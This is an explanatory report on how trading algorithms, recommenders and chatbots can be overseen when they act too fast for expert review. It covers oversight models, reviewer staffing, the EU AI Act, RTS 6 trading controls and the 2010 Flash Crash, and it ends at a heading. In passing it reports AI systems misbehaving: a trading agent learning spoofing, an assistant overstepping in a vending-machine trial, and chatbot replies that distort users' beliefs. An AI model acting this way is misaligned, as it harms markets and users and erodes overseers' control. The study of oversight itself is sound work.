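# Validating AI systems that act too fast for expert review

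## Why experts cannot review decisions made at interaction speed

Validation means gathering evidence that a system is fit for its intended use, both before release and while it runs. For many automated systems, some of that evidence comes from people who review decisions one by one before they take effect. For example, a radiologist checks a scan that software has flagged, or a loan officer reads an application that a model has scored. Other systems, such as trading algorithms, recommender systems and chatbots, work at interaction speed, a pace too fast for a person to approve each response. By the time an expert can review one of their decisions, it has nearly always taken effect.

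### Microseconds, a fraction of a second, seconds

Trading is the extreme case. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British shares over nine weeks in 2015. The messages include orders and cancellations that failed, which made it possible to identify races, moments when several firms went after the same out-of-date price at once. A share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day on average, about one a minute, and the winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, or about 51 million a day, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

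Those data are more than ten years old, but recent measurements show the same order of speed. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) reports that high-frequency systems decide in a few microseconds and that it takes about 29 microseconds to send an order to the exchange and get the result back. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, followed one futures contract on the American exchange CME for over a year and found that the exchange often processes consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. The exchange's data feed sends at most one packet about every 7.5 microseconds. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a light, and the feed can send about 33,000 packets in that time. At this speed, a faulty algorithm can send thousands of bad orders before anybody has read the first.

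A recommender system has longer to act, a fraction of a second between the user's swipe and the moment the next posts or videos must appear. Its volume of decisions comes from the size of its audience. A service with 100 million daily users who each see 200 items (round numbers, for illustration) makes 20 billion choices a day, and hardly any of them would look wrong to an expert who saw them one at a time. Several hundred videos about dieting in a month can harm a fifteen-year-old, even if each video is unremarkable. A reviewer who judged each recommendation separately could approve every one and still miss this cumulative harm.

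A chatbot replies within seconds, and by mid-2025 ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Any harm usually stays inside a private conversation that no third party sees, and the user may not complain. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. An operator who waits for complaints will therefore miss some of the worst cases.

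Harm can also build up over a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive companion chatbot use. The reports do not establish what caused the deaths, but they suggest that a whole conversation may reveal a risk that no single reply does.

### In the loop and on the loop

People use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate them with a causal test. A human is in the loop if the system cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. The distinction does not depend on how closely the person pays attention. Someone who must click "approve" on every item is in the loop even if they read nothing,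 while someone with ten seconds to veto is on the loop because the decision goes through unless they act.

Interaction speed rules out the gate by definition. That leaves the switch, which Baum and Laux divide according to when the person acts:

- In synchronous oversight the person watches live and can stop or change a decision before it takes effect.
- In asynchronous oversight the person reads the logs later, perhaps the next day, and can only change how the system behaves from then on.
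- In anticipatory oversight the person sets the bounds within which the system may act before it runs, and revises them in the light of what it did.

Live review happens before a decision takes effect, and later review happens after, however long the delay. If a bank holds a day's automated decisions overnight and releases them only after somebody has looked, the oversight is slow but still synchronous, because the reviewer can stop any of them. In Baum and Laux's example of emergency braking in a car, the decision always takes effect before anyone can review it, so people can set the sensitivity and trigger distance beforehand but cannot correct the braking as it happens.

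Only synchronous oversight can change the decision under review, so *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats the time before an output takes effect as the most consequential stage for a human check. It also repeats an objection that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised in 1983. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot verify in real time that the computer follows its rules, and can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task" even in industrial control, where the operator often had minutes.

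*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends asking for approval only when the time available for the decision exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise, the action should be kept within limits set in advance. If a reviewer needs ten seconds to judge an order, trading fails this test by a factor of about a million. A chatbot also fails, though by much less, because it has a few seconds to reply and a reviewer needs a minute or two.

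Oversight is still possible at this speed, because it doesn't have to involve reviewing each decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce risk, and measure its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. On their account, a developer who watches a system's aggregate behaviour over several weeks and then retrains it is overseeing it as much as a person who corrects a single output.

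### How many reviewers it would take

No number of extra staff can lengthen the few seconds before a chatbot replies. They could in principle read everything afterwards, and there the obstacle is volume. Take a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That share is the prevalence, and it amounts to 1,000 harmful conversations a day. Suppose the operator sends a random 1% to expert reviewers who spend two minutes on each:

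100,000 conversations × 2 minutes = 200,000 minutes, or about 3,300 hours a day

At six working hours per person, the operator needs about 555 reviewers on duty every day. The 1% of conversations they read will contain, on average, 10 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Reading every conversation would take more than 55,000 people a day for one product. A reviewer who reads 180 conversations a day would see a harmful one about once every 56 working days.

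These figures are invented but plausible. The volume is modest, since ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages would make as few as 10 million conversations only if the average conversation ran to 250 messages. The prevalence is loosely based on two estimates. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of the user's state, and the chatbot may well have answered properly. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed, which is also not a measure of observed harm. The prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is therefore a plausible guess. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can shift the reported numbers considerably.

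Two minutes per conversation is probably an underestimate. Some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, in which the assistant wrote a user's romantic messages word for word, ran to 50 or 100 exchanges or more, and a reviewer would need far longer to follow one of those. Experts can also disagree about what they read. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, the clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

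Better models do not necessarily reduce total harm or the number of reviewers needed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) works through an estimate, based on OpenAI's figures, in which harm per exposure fell to a little over half its earlier level while exposure roughly tripled, so total harm rose. With the same factors applied to the example, the operator would have 30 million conversations a day, nearly 1,700 of them harmful, and would need about 1,670 reviewers to keep reading 1%.

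*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when its capacity grows slowly while a large population can easily add material. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation: repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go on unnoticed long before a specific failure gets through. The EDPS gives the example of social media moderators, who have seconds to judge each item that an automated system has flagged.

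### Where review can go instead

Experts can do their work before release. OpenAI runs structured tests on deliberately difficult conversations, partly because the relevant conversations are too rare in real use for live measurement alone to be enough. The company notes that error rates on these hard cases do not represent error rates in ordinary traffic.

Experts can also check decisions from logs after they have taken effect, which is called asynchronous monitoring. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a small case for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course each reviewed at least five anonymised conversations per week from the logs of an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback first, so it went into the model only once during the study.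 A student who got a bad explanation in week two had presumably handed in the exercise long before the feedback reached the model. The tutors disliked not seeing whether their interventions made any difference.

Experts can reduce their workload by auditing a sample of decisions to estimate how the rest went, although it is hard to prove much about very rare failures from a sample. They can also review only the cases that a rule or another model flags, but then they depend on that rule or model to flag the right ones. Some flagged cases can wait for a person. A chatbot can give a stock answer in the meantime, and a feed can leave a video out until somebody has watched it. Waiting is less useful to a trading firm, because an order held for review will usually miss its price.

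Every one of these moves leaves most decisions without an expert reader, so the disagreement is about what should stand in for one. There are four main views:

- A trained person should watch the system as it runs, with the authority and the means to halt it or set aside what it has decided.
- Engineers and risk managers should fix limits in advance, and the system should stop at those limits without waiting for anybody.
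- The operator should judge the system by its measured effects on markets and users in live use.
- A monitor, an automated check that is often itself an AI model, should score every exchange, since only a machine can keep up with another machine.

An operator can combine safeguards, and a trading firm with hard limits on its orders will normally also have somebody watching a screen. The dispute is over which safeguard can be relied on when the others fail, and it depends on four questions. The first is how much a sample can prove about failures that occur once in ten thousand cases. The second is whether reviewers who have the power to override a system catch its errors in practice. The third is whether somebody can detect a fault soon enough to matter when the harm is sudden. The fourth is who must answer for a decision that nobody reviewed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the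 speed and volume of AI agents already exceed the span of control of the person legally responsible for them, even when that person oversees only one agent.

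## The case for a person who can intervene

Supporters of this view want someone to monitor the system and be able to stop it. They rarely expect that person to approve each trade or reply.

The best argument for a person who can intervene is that people notice problems that the people writing the rules didn't foresee. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. In a later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Few people would think to write a rule against ordering live fish, but almost anyone who saw the order would have questioned it.

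*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, describes how a self-learning trading algorithm may learn that placing buy orders before it sells pushes the price up. The algorithm learns only that this is profitable, whereas a supervisor can recognise it as spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders. Gaube and colleagues likewise include judging fairness and spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's tasks.

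Another argument for human review is that the people affected are owed it, even if reviewers are no more accurate than the machine. Someone whose account a platform has closed can explain their circumstances to a person, who can treat the explanation as a reason to change the decision. EU data protection law partly recognises this. When a company is allowed to make a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally lets that person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The argument is strong for a closed account, weak for a single recommended video, and nearly irrelevant to a trade between two firms.

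Finally, somebody who can stop a system has a reason to understand it. A trader who may have to explain why she let an algorithm run will want to know what it does before she switches it on. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, builds on this in *AI in Trading* (2026). It wants every market-facing AI agent to have an owner of the code and a business owner who oversees its use and risk. It adds that accountable people need alerts about the system's outputs, ways to intervene, and the information to act in time. The argument fails without these, and Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no power to do so.

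### What Article 14 asks for

The EU AI Act turns much of this view into law for the systems it classes as high-risk. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
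- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Only one provision in the article requires people to approve a system's output before anyone acts on it. When a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. The rest of the article allows oversight by a person who watches the system and can step in.

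Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. An overseer could therefore have every ability it lists and still be too slow. A "safe state" is also hard to define in some settings. If a trader halts an algorithm halfway through a hedge (a second trade meant to offset the risk of the first), the firm still carries the risk that the unfinished half would have covered.

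None of this applies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

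Even then, it will cover little of what trading algorithms, recommenders and chatbots do. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists Annex III's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

- **Trading** is outside. The finance entry that comes closest concerns the creditworthiness of individuals, and the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 say that stock trading is not an "essential" service in any case, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports.
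- **Recommenders** are mostly outside. An ordinary video feed fits none of the eight areas, though a system that targets job advertisements at particular people could fall under employment.
- **Chatbots** could be inside. On Hogan Lovells' reading of the draft, a general-purpose chatbot counts as high-risk if its documentation doesn't consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses. The firm calls this a very significant expansion.

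Addleshaw Goddard explains that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because the system's purpose stays the same. The Act does, however, require human oversight of every system in that class. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these oversight duties suit AI agents at all, since companies build agents to work largely without people.

### When there is no time to review

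American medical regulation is clearer about time. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software. In practice, the software has to show what patient information it used and explain, in terms a clinician can follow, how it reached its advice.

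Software for time-critical decisions fails the independent-review test. If a program warns that a patient is about to develop sepsis, the clinician must act before they can work through the reasons, however clearly the program explains them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took this position in its 2022 guidance. Its January 2026 revision was more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation, but kept the test and the FDA's position on time-critical uses.

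If software fails the test, the FDA can regulate it as a device, and the manufacturer may have to show that the software itself is safe and effective. The FDA therefore counts a human check only where the person has time to make it. By that standard, a trading supervisor can't count as a check on individual orders, although she may still be a good check on the algorithm's behaviour over an afternoon.

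### What the AFM and the FMSB said about trading

EU rules specific to trading firms cover the supervision of algorithms, which the AI Act doesn't address. According to the FMSB, current AI models in trading are part of larger systems with layers of control that don't use AI, and "oversight and intervention ultimately rest with human traders". It doesn't expect firms to hand that supervision to AI in the near term.

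However, most of the protection the FMSB describes is automatic. Price collars, maximum order sizes and position limits check a model's output before it reaches the market. Traders supervise the whole process and intervene when something looks wrong. The FMSB also expects practical limits on how far complex models can be explained, and would rather firms monitored the models' outputs. It bases this account on discussions with its members, so the account is good evidence of how firms say they work, but much weaker evidence that their traders stop faults in time.

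The AFM calls ongoing human oversight "essential", but mainly to validate that models are ethical and fit their intended purpose, and to keep them from acting on distorted signals. This work can be done slowly, before release or between trading days. The AFM also says that systems should always remain controllable and that firms stay fully accountable for them. It proposes a "sponsor-of-record" for every agent that can submit, change, route or cancel orders. The sponsor could be a company, so the proposal ensures that someone is accountable for the agent, but not that a person is monitoring its trading. For self-learning algorithms, the AFM wants firms to log interventions, which would at least let a supervisor check whether anyone ever intervenes.

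The AFM's *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), a news item published with the report, leaves it to firms to decide what boundaries apply and how they supervise possible interventions. The regulator has asked for human oversight but has not specified how quickly anyone must be able to act.

Others in finance are less confident. At a June meeting recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks and technology firms said that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, but that this may not be practical in all contexts. They suggested more testing, including war games that simulate how a system could fail. These are the members' views, not the Bank's policy. They also concern people who must approve decisions, who have much more to do than a person who can halt a system.

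### Four ways to keep a person involved

Designers can give people a useful role in a fast system in several ways. The most important design choice is what happens when the person does nothing, because people will often do nothing when the volume is high.

| Design | What the person sees | How long they have | If they do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation by risk or uncertainty | A single case and the reason for flagging it | Minutes or hours, if the case can wait | A holding reply stays up or the item stays hidden; without a hold, the system's decision stands |
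| Handover of a chat | The conversation so far, perhaps with a summary | As long as the user will wait | The user waits, leaves or goes back to the chatbot |
| Delay before an irreversible action | The proposed action and its likely effects | A fixed period, from minutes to days | The action lapses or goes ahead, depending on the default |
| On-the-loop supervision | Alerts and totals, such as positions and losses | No guaranteed time | The system keeps running until an automatic limit stops it |

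Escalation can depend on the stakes or on the model's own uncertainty. A chatbot operator might send reviewers every conversation that mentions suicide, or every one in which the model's confidence falls below some threshold. If the chatbot in the earlier example escalated one in a thousand of its 10 million daily conversations, reviewers would have 10,000 to read each day. At the same pace, that would take about 56 people, compared with 555 for a random 1%. Escalation only prevents harm if the case can wait for review, which a trading order usually can't.

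Handover replaces the chatbot with a person in the middle of a conversation. Gaube and colleagues note that the person needs enough awareness of the situation to take over safely. But a user in distress won't wait while the person reads 100 earlier messages. A machine-written summary is faster, but if the same model writes it, it may leave out whatever the model misunderstood. The FMSB sees a similar risk in sales traders who come to rely on AI-generated summaries of their clients.

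Staffing is the other problem. If 500 users an hour each need a person for ten minutes, 83 staff will be busy constantly, and that number could double on a bad evening. An operator has to decide beforehand what users get when nobody is free. For a user at risk, a message with a crisis line's number is a better default than letting the chatbot carry on.

Delaying an action so that a person can intervene works when the action is slow or rare enough to wait. A chatbot with access to a user's accounts might look up a balance immediately but hold a large transfer for an hour. If the transfer goes through unless somebody objects, a distracted person will let it through. Requiring approval is safer when the action can't be undone, but it makes more work and can lead people to approve by reflex.

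Trading firms can't delay individual orders in this way, but they can delay the decisions around them. A new version of an algorithm or a higher position limit can wait overnight for sign-off. After a halt, a firm can require a person to work out what went wrong before trading restarts. Recommender operators could similarly show a new video to a small audience and hold back wider distribution until a reviewer has watched it.

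**On-the-loop supervision** is the only one of the four that takes place while the system runs at full speed. The supervisor has a kill switch, which halts the system at once and, in trading, cancels its open orders. Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second and the supervisor takes 30 seconds to read an alert, decide that it is real and press the switch. The algorithm will have sent 30,000 orders by then, but if the fault would otherwise have run for half an hour, the supervisor has prevented another 1.77 million.

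Supervisors need the authority to stop a system as much as they need a button that stops it. A supervisor who needs a manager's permission to halt a profitable algorithm will be slower, and one who expects blame for a false alarm may wait for more evidence. People can also fail to pay attention. In 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked past a long list of warnings on an order he had entered incorrectly.

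### The errors a system is sure about

A system that escalates to a person only when it is uncertain won't escalate the errors it makes with confidence. The FMSB describes a self-learning agent that takes a short-term price movement as a trading signal without detecting that its own trading is causing the movement. It trades faster, which pushes the price further and seems to confirm the signal. A confidence score based on that signal would rise as the error got worse, so the agent would become less likely to escalate as the need for a person grew.

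Escalation can also make reviewers look better than they are. Suppose the chatbot in the example is unsure about 600 of its 1,000 harmful conversations a day. Reviewers who caught all 600 would appear to have missed nothing, because the other 400 never reached them.

Random checks solve part of the problem. Suppose the operator has 56 more people read another 10,000 conversations a day, drawn at random from those the system did not escalate. They will find a confident error every two and a half days on average, or about 36 in three months. That is enough to show that the blind spot exists, and perhaps what the cases have in common, so that developers can retrain the model or change the escalation rule. But about 36,000 confident errors will have occurred in those three months, so the checks do very little for people whose conversations were not sampled.

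The operator can also use outside triggers, which start a review on evidence that doesn't depend on the system's confidence. A trading supervisor can act on a sudden loss or a call from the exchange. A recommender's operator can count how many dieting videos the feed has shown to one teenager in a month. A chatbot's users can ask for a person, but that trigger is unreliable on its own, as the user ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest. Complaints from relatives, or a count of each user's daily hours with the chatbot, could catch some cases that users would never report.

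Outside triggers and random checks together answer the objection reasonably well, but they somewhat weaken the original argument. That argument was that a person could notice problems no rule foresaw, and most outside triggers are rules about what to count. Random checks keep more of this advantage because a reviewer can object to anything in the conversation, including a problem nobody thought to look for.

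## The case for limits fixed before the system runs

A supervisor may need half a minute to stop a faulty trading algorithm. Software can reject a bad order in microseconds, but only if someone has defined beforehand what counts as bad. Trading firms therefore test an algorithm before release and set numerical limits that a program checks on every order. These limits cap the damage the algorithm can do before a person stops it, though they don't show that any particular order is sensible.

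*Illusion of Control*, a paper on generative AI in finance, argues that regulators and firms should move from human oversight to built-in safeguards. It proposes circuit breakers that adjust to conditions, constraints approved before a model runs, and self-monitoring that passes only ambiguous cases to people. Its evidence includes past failures such as the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Such failures can be evidence that people reacted too slowly, but not of how well the proposed safeguards would have worked instead.

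### One order and its checks

Suppose a fund wants to buy 20,000 shares that trade at €50 each. Buying €1 million worth at once could push the price up, so an algorithm splits this "parent" order into 40 "child" orders of 500 shares, worth €25,000 each. Each child order must pass the pre-trade controls in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) before it leaves the trading firm. The industry calls the regulation RTS 6, and the UK has kept it in its own law. It lets each firm set its own limits, so the ones below are invented.

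| Control | Example limit | An error it stops | An error it lets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price collar | 3% above or below the last price | A price of €500 instead of €50 | A poor purchase at €51 |
| Maximum order value | €100,000 | 1,000 shares of a company that trades at €500 | Several wrong orders just under the limit |
| Maximum order volume | 2,000 shares | 50,000 shares of a company that trades at €1 | Several wrong orders just under the limit |
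| Message limit | 100 messages a second | A flood of orders and cancellations | A loop that sends one order a second |
| Repeated-execution throttle | 60 runs of the strategy | A loop at any speed | A single bad decision |
| Position limit | €5 million in one share | Small purchases that add up | A loss on the first €5 million |

RTS 6 requires price collars to apply both to each order and over a period of time. If a collar only compared each order with the last trade, 23 trades in a row, each 3% lower than the one before, could halve the price without triggering it.

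Slicing a parent order into child orders creates a similar gap. If the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and keeps sending child orders, each one looks normal on its own. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, therefore expects firms to apply the volume and value limits to the parent order too, and to check the running total of its child orders. In the example, that check would stop the loop after the fortieth child order.

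Most of these limits can be set as soft or hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader that an order is close to a limit but lets the trader send it anyway. A hard block stops the order, and the trader can't override it. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. It also recommends that overriding a soft block require an active step, such as entering the order again. The Citigroup trader's error in 2022 suggests that one click is too easy.

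A firm may still submit an order that a hard block has stopped, but only in exceptional circumstances and for one specific trade. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, which keeps the decision away from a trader who may be in a hurry and want the profit. In a fast market, the opportunity will usually have gone by the time anyone else has decided, so the protection makes the firm miss some good trades.

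An order that passes the firm's checks faces further checks outside the firm. If a client trades through a broker's connection, its orders must also pass the broker's controls, which only the broker may set. The exchange has pre-trade controls and mechanisms for managing volatility, and it can suspend a member's access, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017).

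Finally, RTS 6 requires a kill switch that works at every exchange the firm uses. The firm must be able to cancel some or all of its orders, so it has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so the firm still needs a plan for the positions they leave.

In the earlier example, an algorithm sends 1,000 faulty orders a second and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to react. If each order is worth €25,000 and all of them are filled, the firm will have bought €750 million of shares before she presses the switch. A limit of 100 messages a second would reduce that to €75 million, which could still ruin a small firm. The position limit of €5 million would stop the buying after 200 orders, or two seconds at that rate, before the supervisor could react.

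### What firms must do before and after release

RTS 6 requires firms to test a trading algorithm away from live trading before they deploy it. The tests must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Firms must also run conformance tests. These check that the algorithm interacts properly with the exchange's system for matching buyers and sellers and processes the exchange's data correctly, but not whether its trading strategy is sound.

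A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release. Before the algorithm starts, the firm sets limits on how many instruments it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and how many exchanges it may use. A firm can start with cautious limits and raise them as evidence from live trading builds up.

Each year the firm must assess and validate its algorithms, governance and emergency plans. The risk management function writes a validation report, the internal audit function checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies listed in the report.

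The annual assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the past six months. These tests measure capacity and are weak evidence that the algorithm will make sensible decisions in a market that busy. The margin could also be too small. If a firm's busiest day had three times its normal volume, the test would reach six times normal, but during the Flash Crash of 2010, some market makers who had fallen back on manual trading faced a nearly tenfold increase.

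The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithm in real time, with systems that generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. An algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second could send up to 5,000 before anyone is alerted, so alerts are mainly useful for faults that the automatic limits slow down or miss.

The main American rule, Rule 15c3-5, is less detailed. The SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted it in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, including those that lend their access to customers. They must document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to limit the financial exposure this access creates. In practice, their systems have to reject orders that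 exceed preset limits on credit, capital, price or size.

Firms test their market access controls periodically, and the chief executive must give a certification each year based on the results, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA's *Market Access* explains that brokers must also control their risks to avoid endangering other market participants, the integrity of trading or the stability of the financial system.

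Both sets of rules let firms choose their own thresholds. Two firms of the same size may both have the required control, one with a position limit of €5 million and the other with a limit of €500 million, but the second could lose a hundred times as much before the control took effect.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about twenty minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructs the events. The figures below come from the report's summary, published in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

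At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The report doesn't name the seller, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed.

The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. An earlier sale, which combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume, needed more than five hours for its first 75,000 contracts.

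High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms hold positions only briefly, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. The traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The algorithm measured only volume, so its nine per cent target would have allowed it to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to a burst that added only 200 contracts of real demand.

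By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. Then a safeguard at the exchange, CME's Stop Logic, paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover.

The crisis in individual shares continued after the E-mini recovered. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices crossed preset limits, and staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to resume. Some firms returned with less money to trade, and a significant number withdrew completely. Where no serious buyers remained, some sell orders matched placeholder quotes that market makers had never expected anyone to use, at prices as low as a cent a share. Some buy orders went through at $100,000 a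 share. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40.

The evidence for fixed limits is mixed here. The regulators' staff point out that the original algorithm had no price limit, and one would have slowed or stopped its selling. The five-second halt came at the right moment, although nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it. However, the limits at individual firms made the second crisis worse, because many firms stopped trading at once to protect themselves and hardly anyone was left to buy.

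### How a trading halt gives people time

The five-second halt in the E-mini probably helped because it let buyers' orders collect while the selling stopped, and gave algorithms time to reset. A person can do very little in five seconds, but the halt did not require anyone to understand what had gone wrong.

Longer halts let people do more. After the crash, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five. In five minutes a trader can check a price against another source, call a colleague, and decide whether to change a limit or turn an algorithm off. The halt stops every algorithm trading that share, so no firm loses out to its competitors by taking time to think.

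Limits fixed in advance matter because firms don't all pause at the same time. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, compares the firms to spectators in a stadium. If everyone stands or everyone sits, everyone can see, but if half stand and half sit, it is a mess. Participants told the investigators that they had run into limits on positions, risk, losses and system capacity, and weren't sure that the prices on their screens were real. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23%, and there weren't enough buyers in the whole market to purchase $25 million worth before the price fell further.

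Exchanges can also keep a market open but forbid trades outside a band around recent prices. Berman favoured this because it lets prices recover on their own and makes absurd trades less likely, but he noted that it treats the symptom and not necessarily the cause. In 2020, some futures contracts on American share indices had similar limits, set at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, according to the law firm Sidley's guide *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020).

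Regulators still worry about how well exchanges manage sharp market swings. *CFTC Urges Tighter Market Safeguards to Prevent Trading Chaos amid Volatility* (Kirui, 2025) reports that CFTC staff reminded exchanges and clearing houses of this duty in May 2025.

### How well firms follow the rules

The best recent evidence on firms' practice comes from the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA chose ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. It read each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment, validation report and supporting evidence, then requested more data and met the firms to discuss areas of concern.

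All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on their internal servers, so that an order that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm. Firms also released new algorithms slowly, starting with small trades that staff examined closely. Before moving an algorithm to another market, many firms reviewed it as if it were new, even if they had used it for years. Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review, in 2018.

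The weaknesses lay more in testing and in who was responsible for what:

- Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions.
- Some firms had not clearly written down what counts as a material change to an algorithm.
- Some firms hadn't defined who owned their pre-trade and post-trade controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how these worked.
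- Firms that bought algorithms from others relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some didn't understand well how the vendor had developed the algorithms.
- Some firms considered the risk of misconduct more thoroughly after trading than during testing.

These gaps matter even at a firm whose limits work. For example, if nobody is clearly responsible for a limit, it can stay at last year's level while the algorithm it constrains changes.

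In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, the FCA said it had asked two of the firms to attest that they would make progress. By September 2025 it had made no further data requests as part of its ongoing supervision of these controls.

The review is good evidence that firms have the controls and take them seriously, but weaker evidence that the controls stop faults, because the FCA worked mainly from documents and meetings and doesn't report how often a limit caught a bad order or missed one. Ten firms are also too few to represent the industry, and the FCA doesn't claim they do.

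ESMA reported similar findings from a wider exercise that EU regulators carried out in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic markets two years earlier. Most firms had made pre-trade controls part of their trading and risk management, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust. ESMA now expects firms to count how often each limit triggers and to use those counts when revising it. This is a sensible way to find badly set limits. A collar that never triggers may be too wide to be useful, and if one triggers fifty times a day, it may be stopping good orders or traders may be learning to ignore it.

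### Algorithms that change after the test

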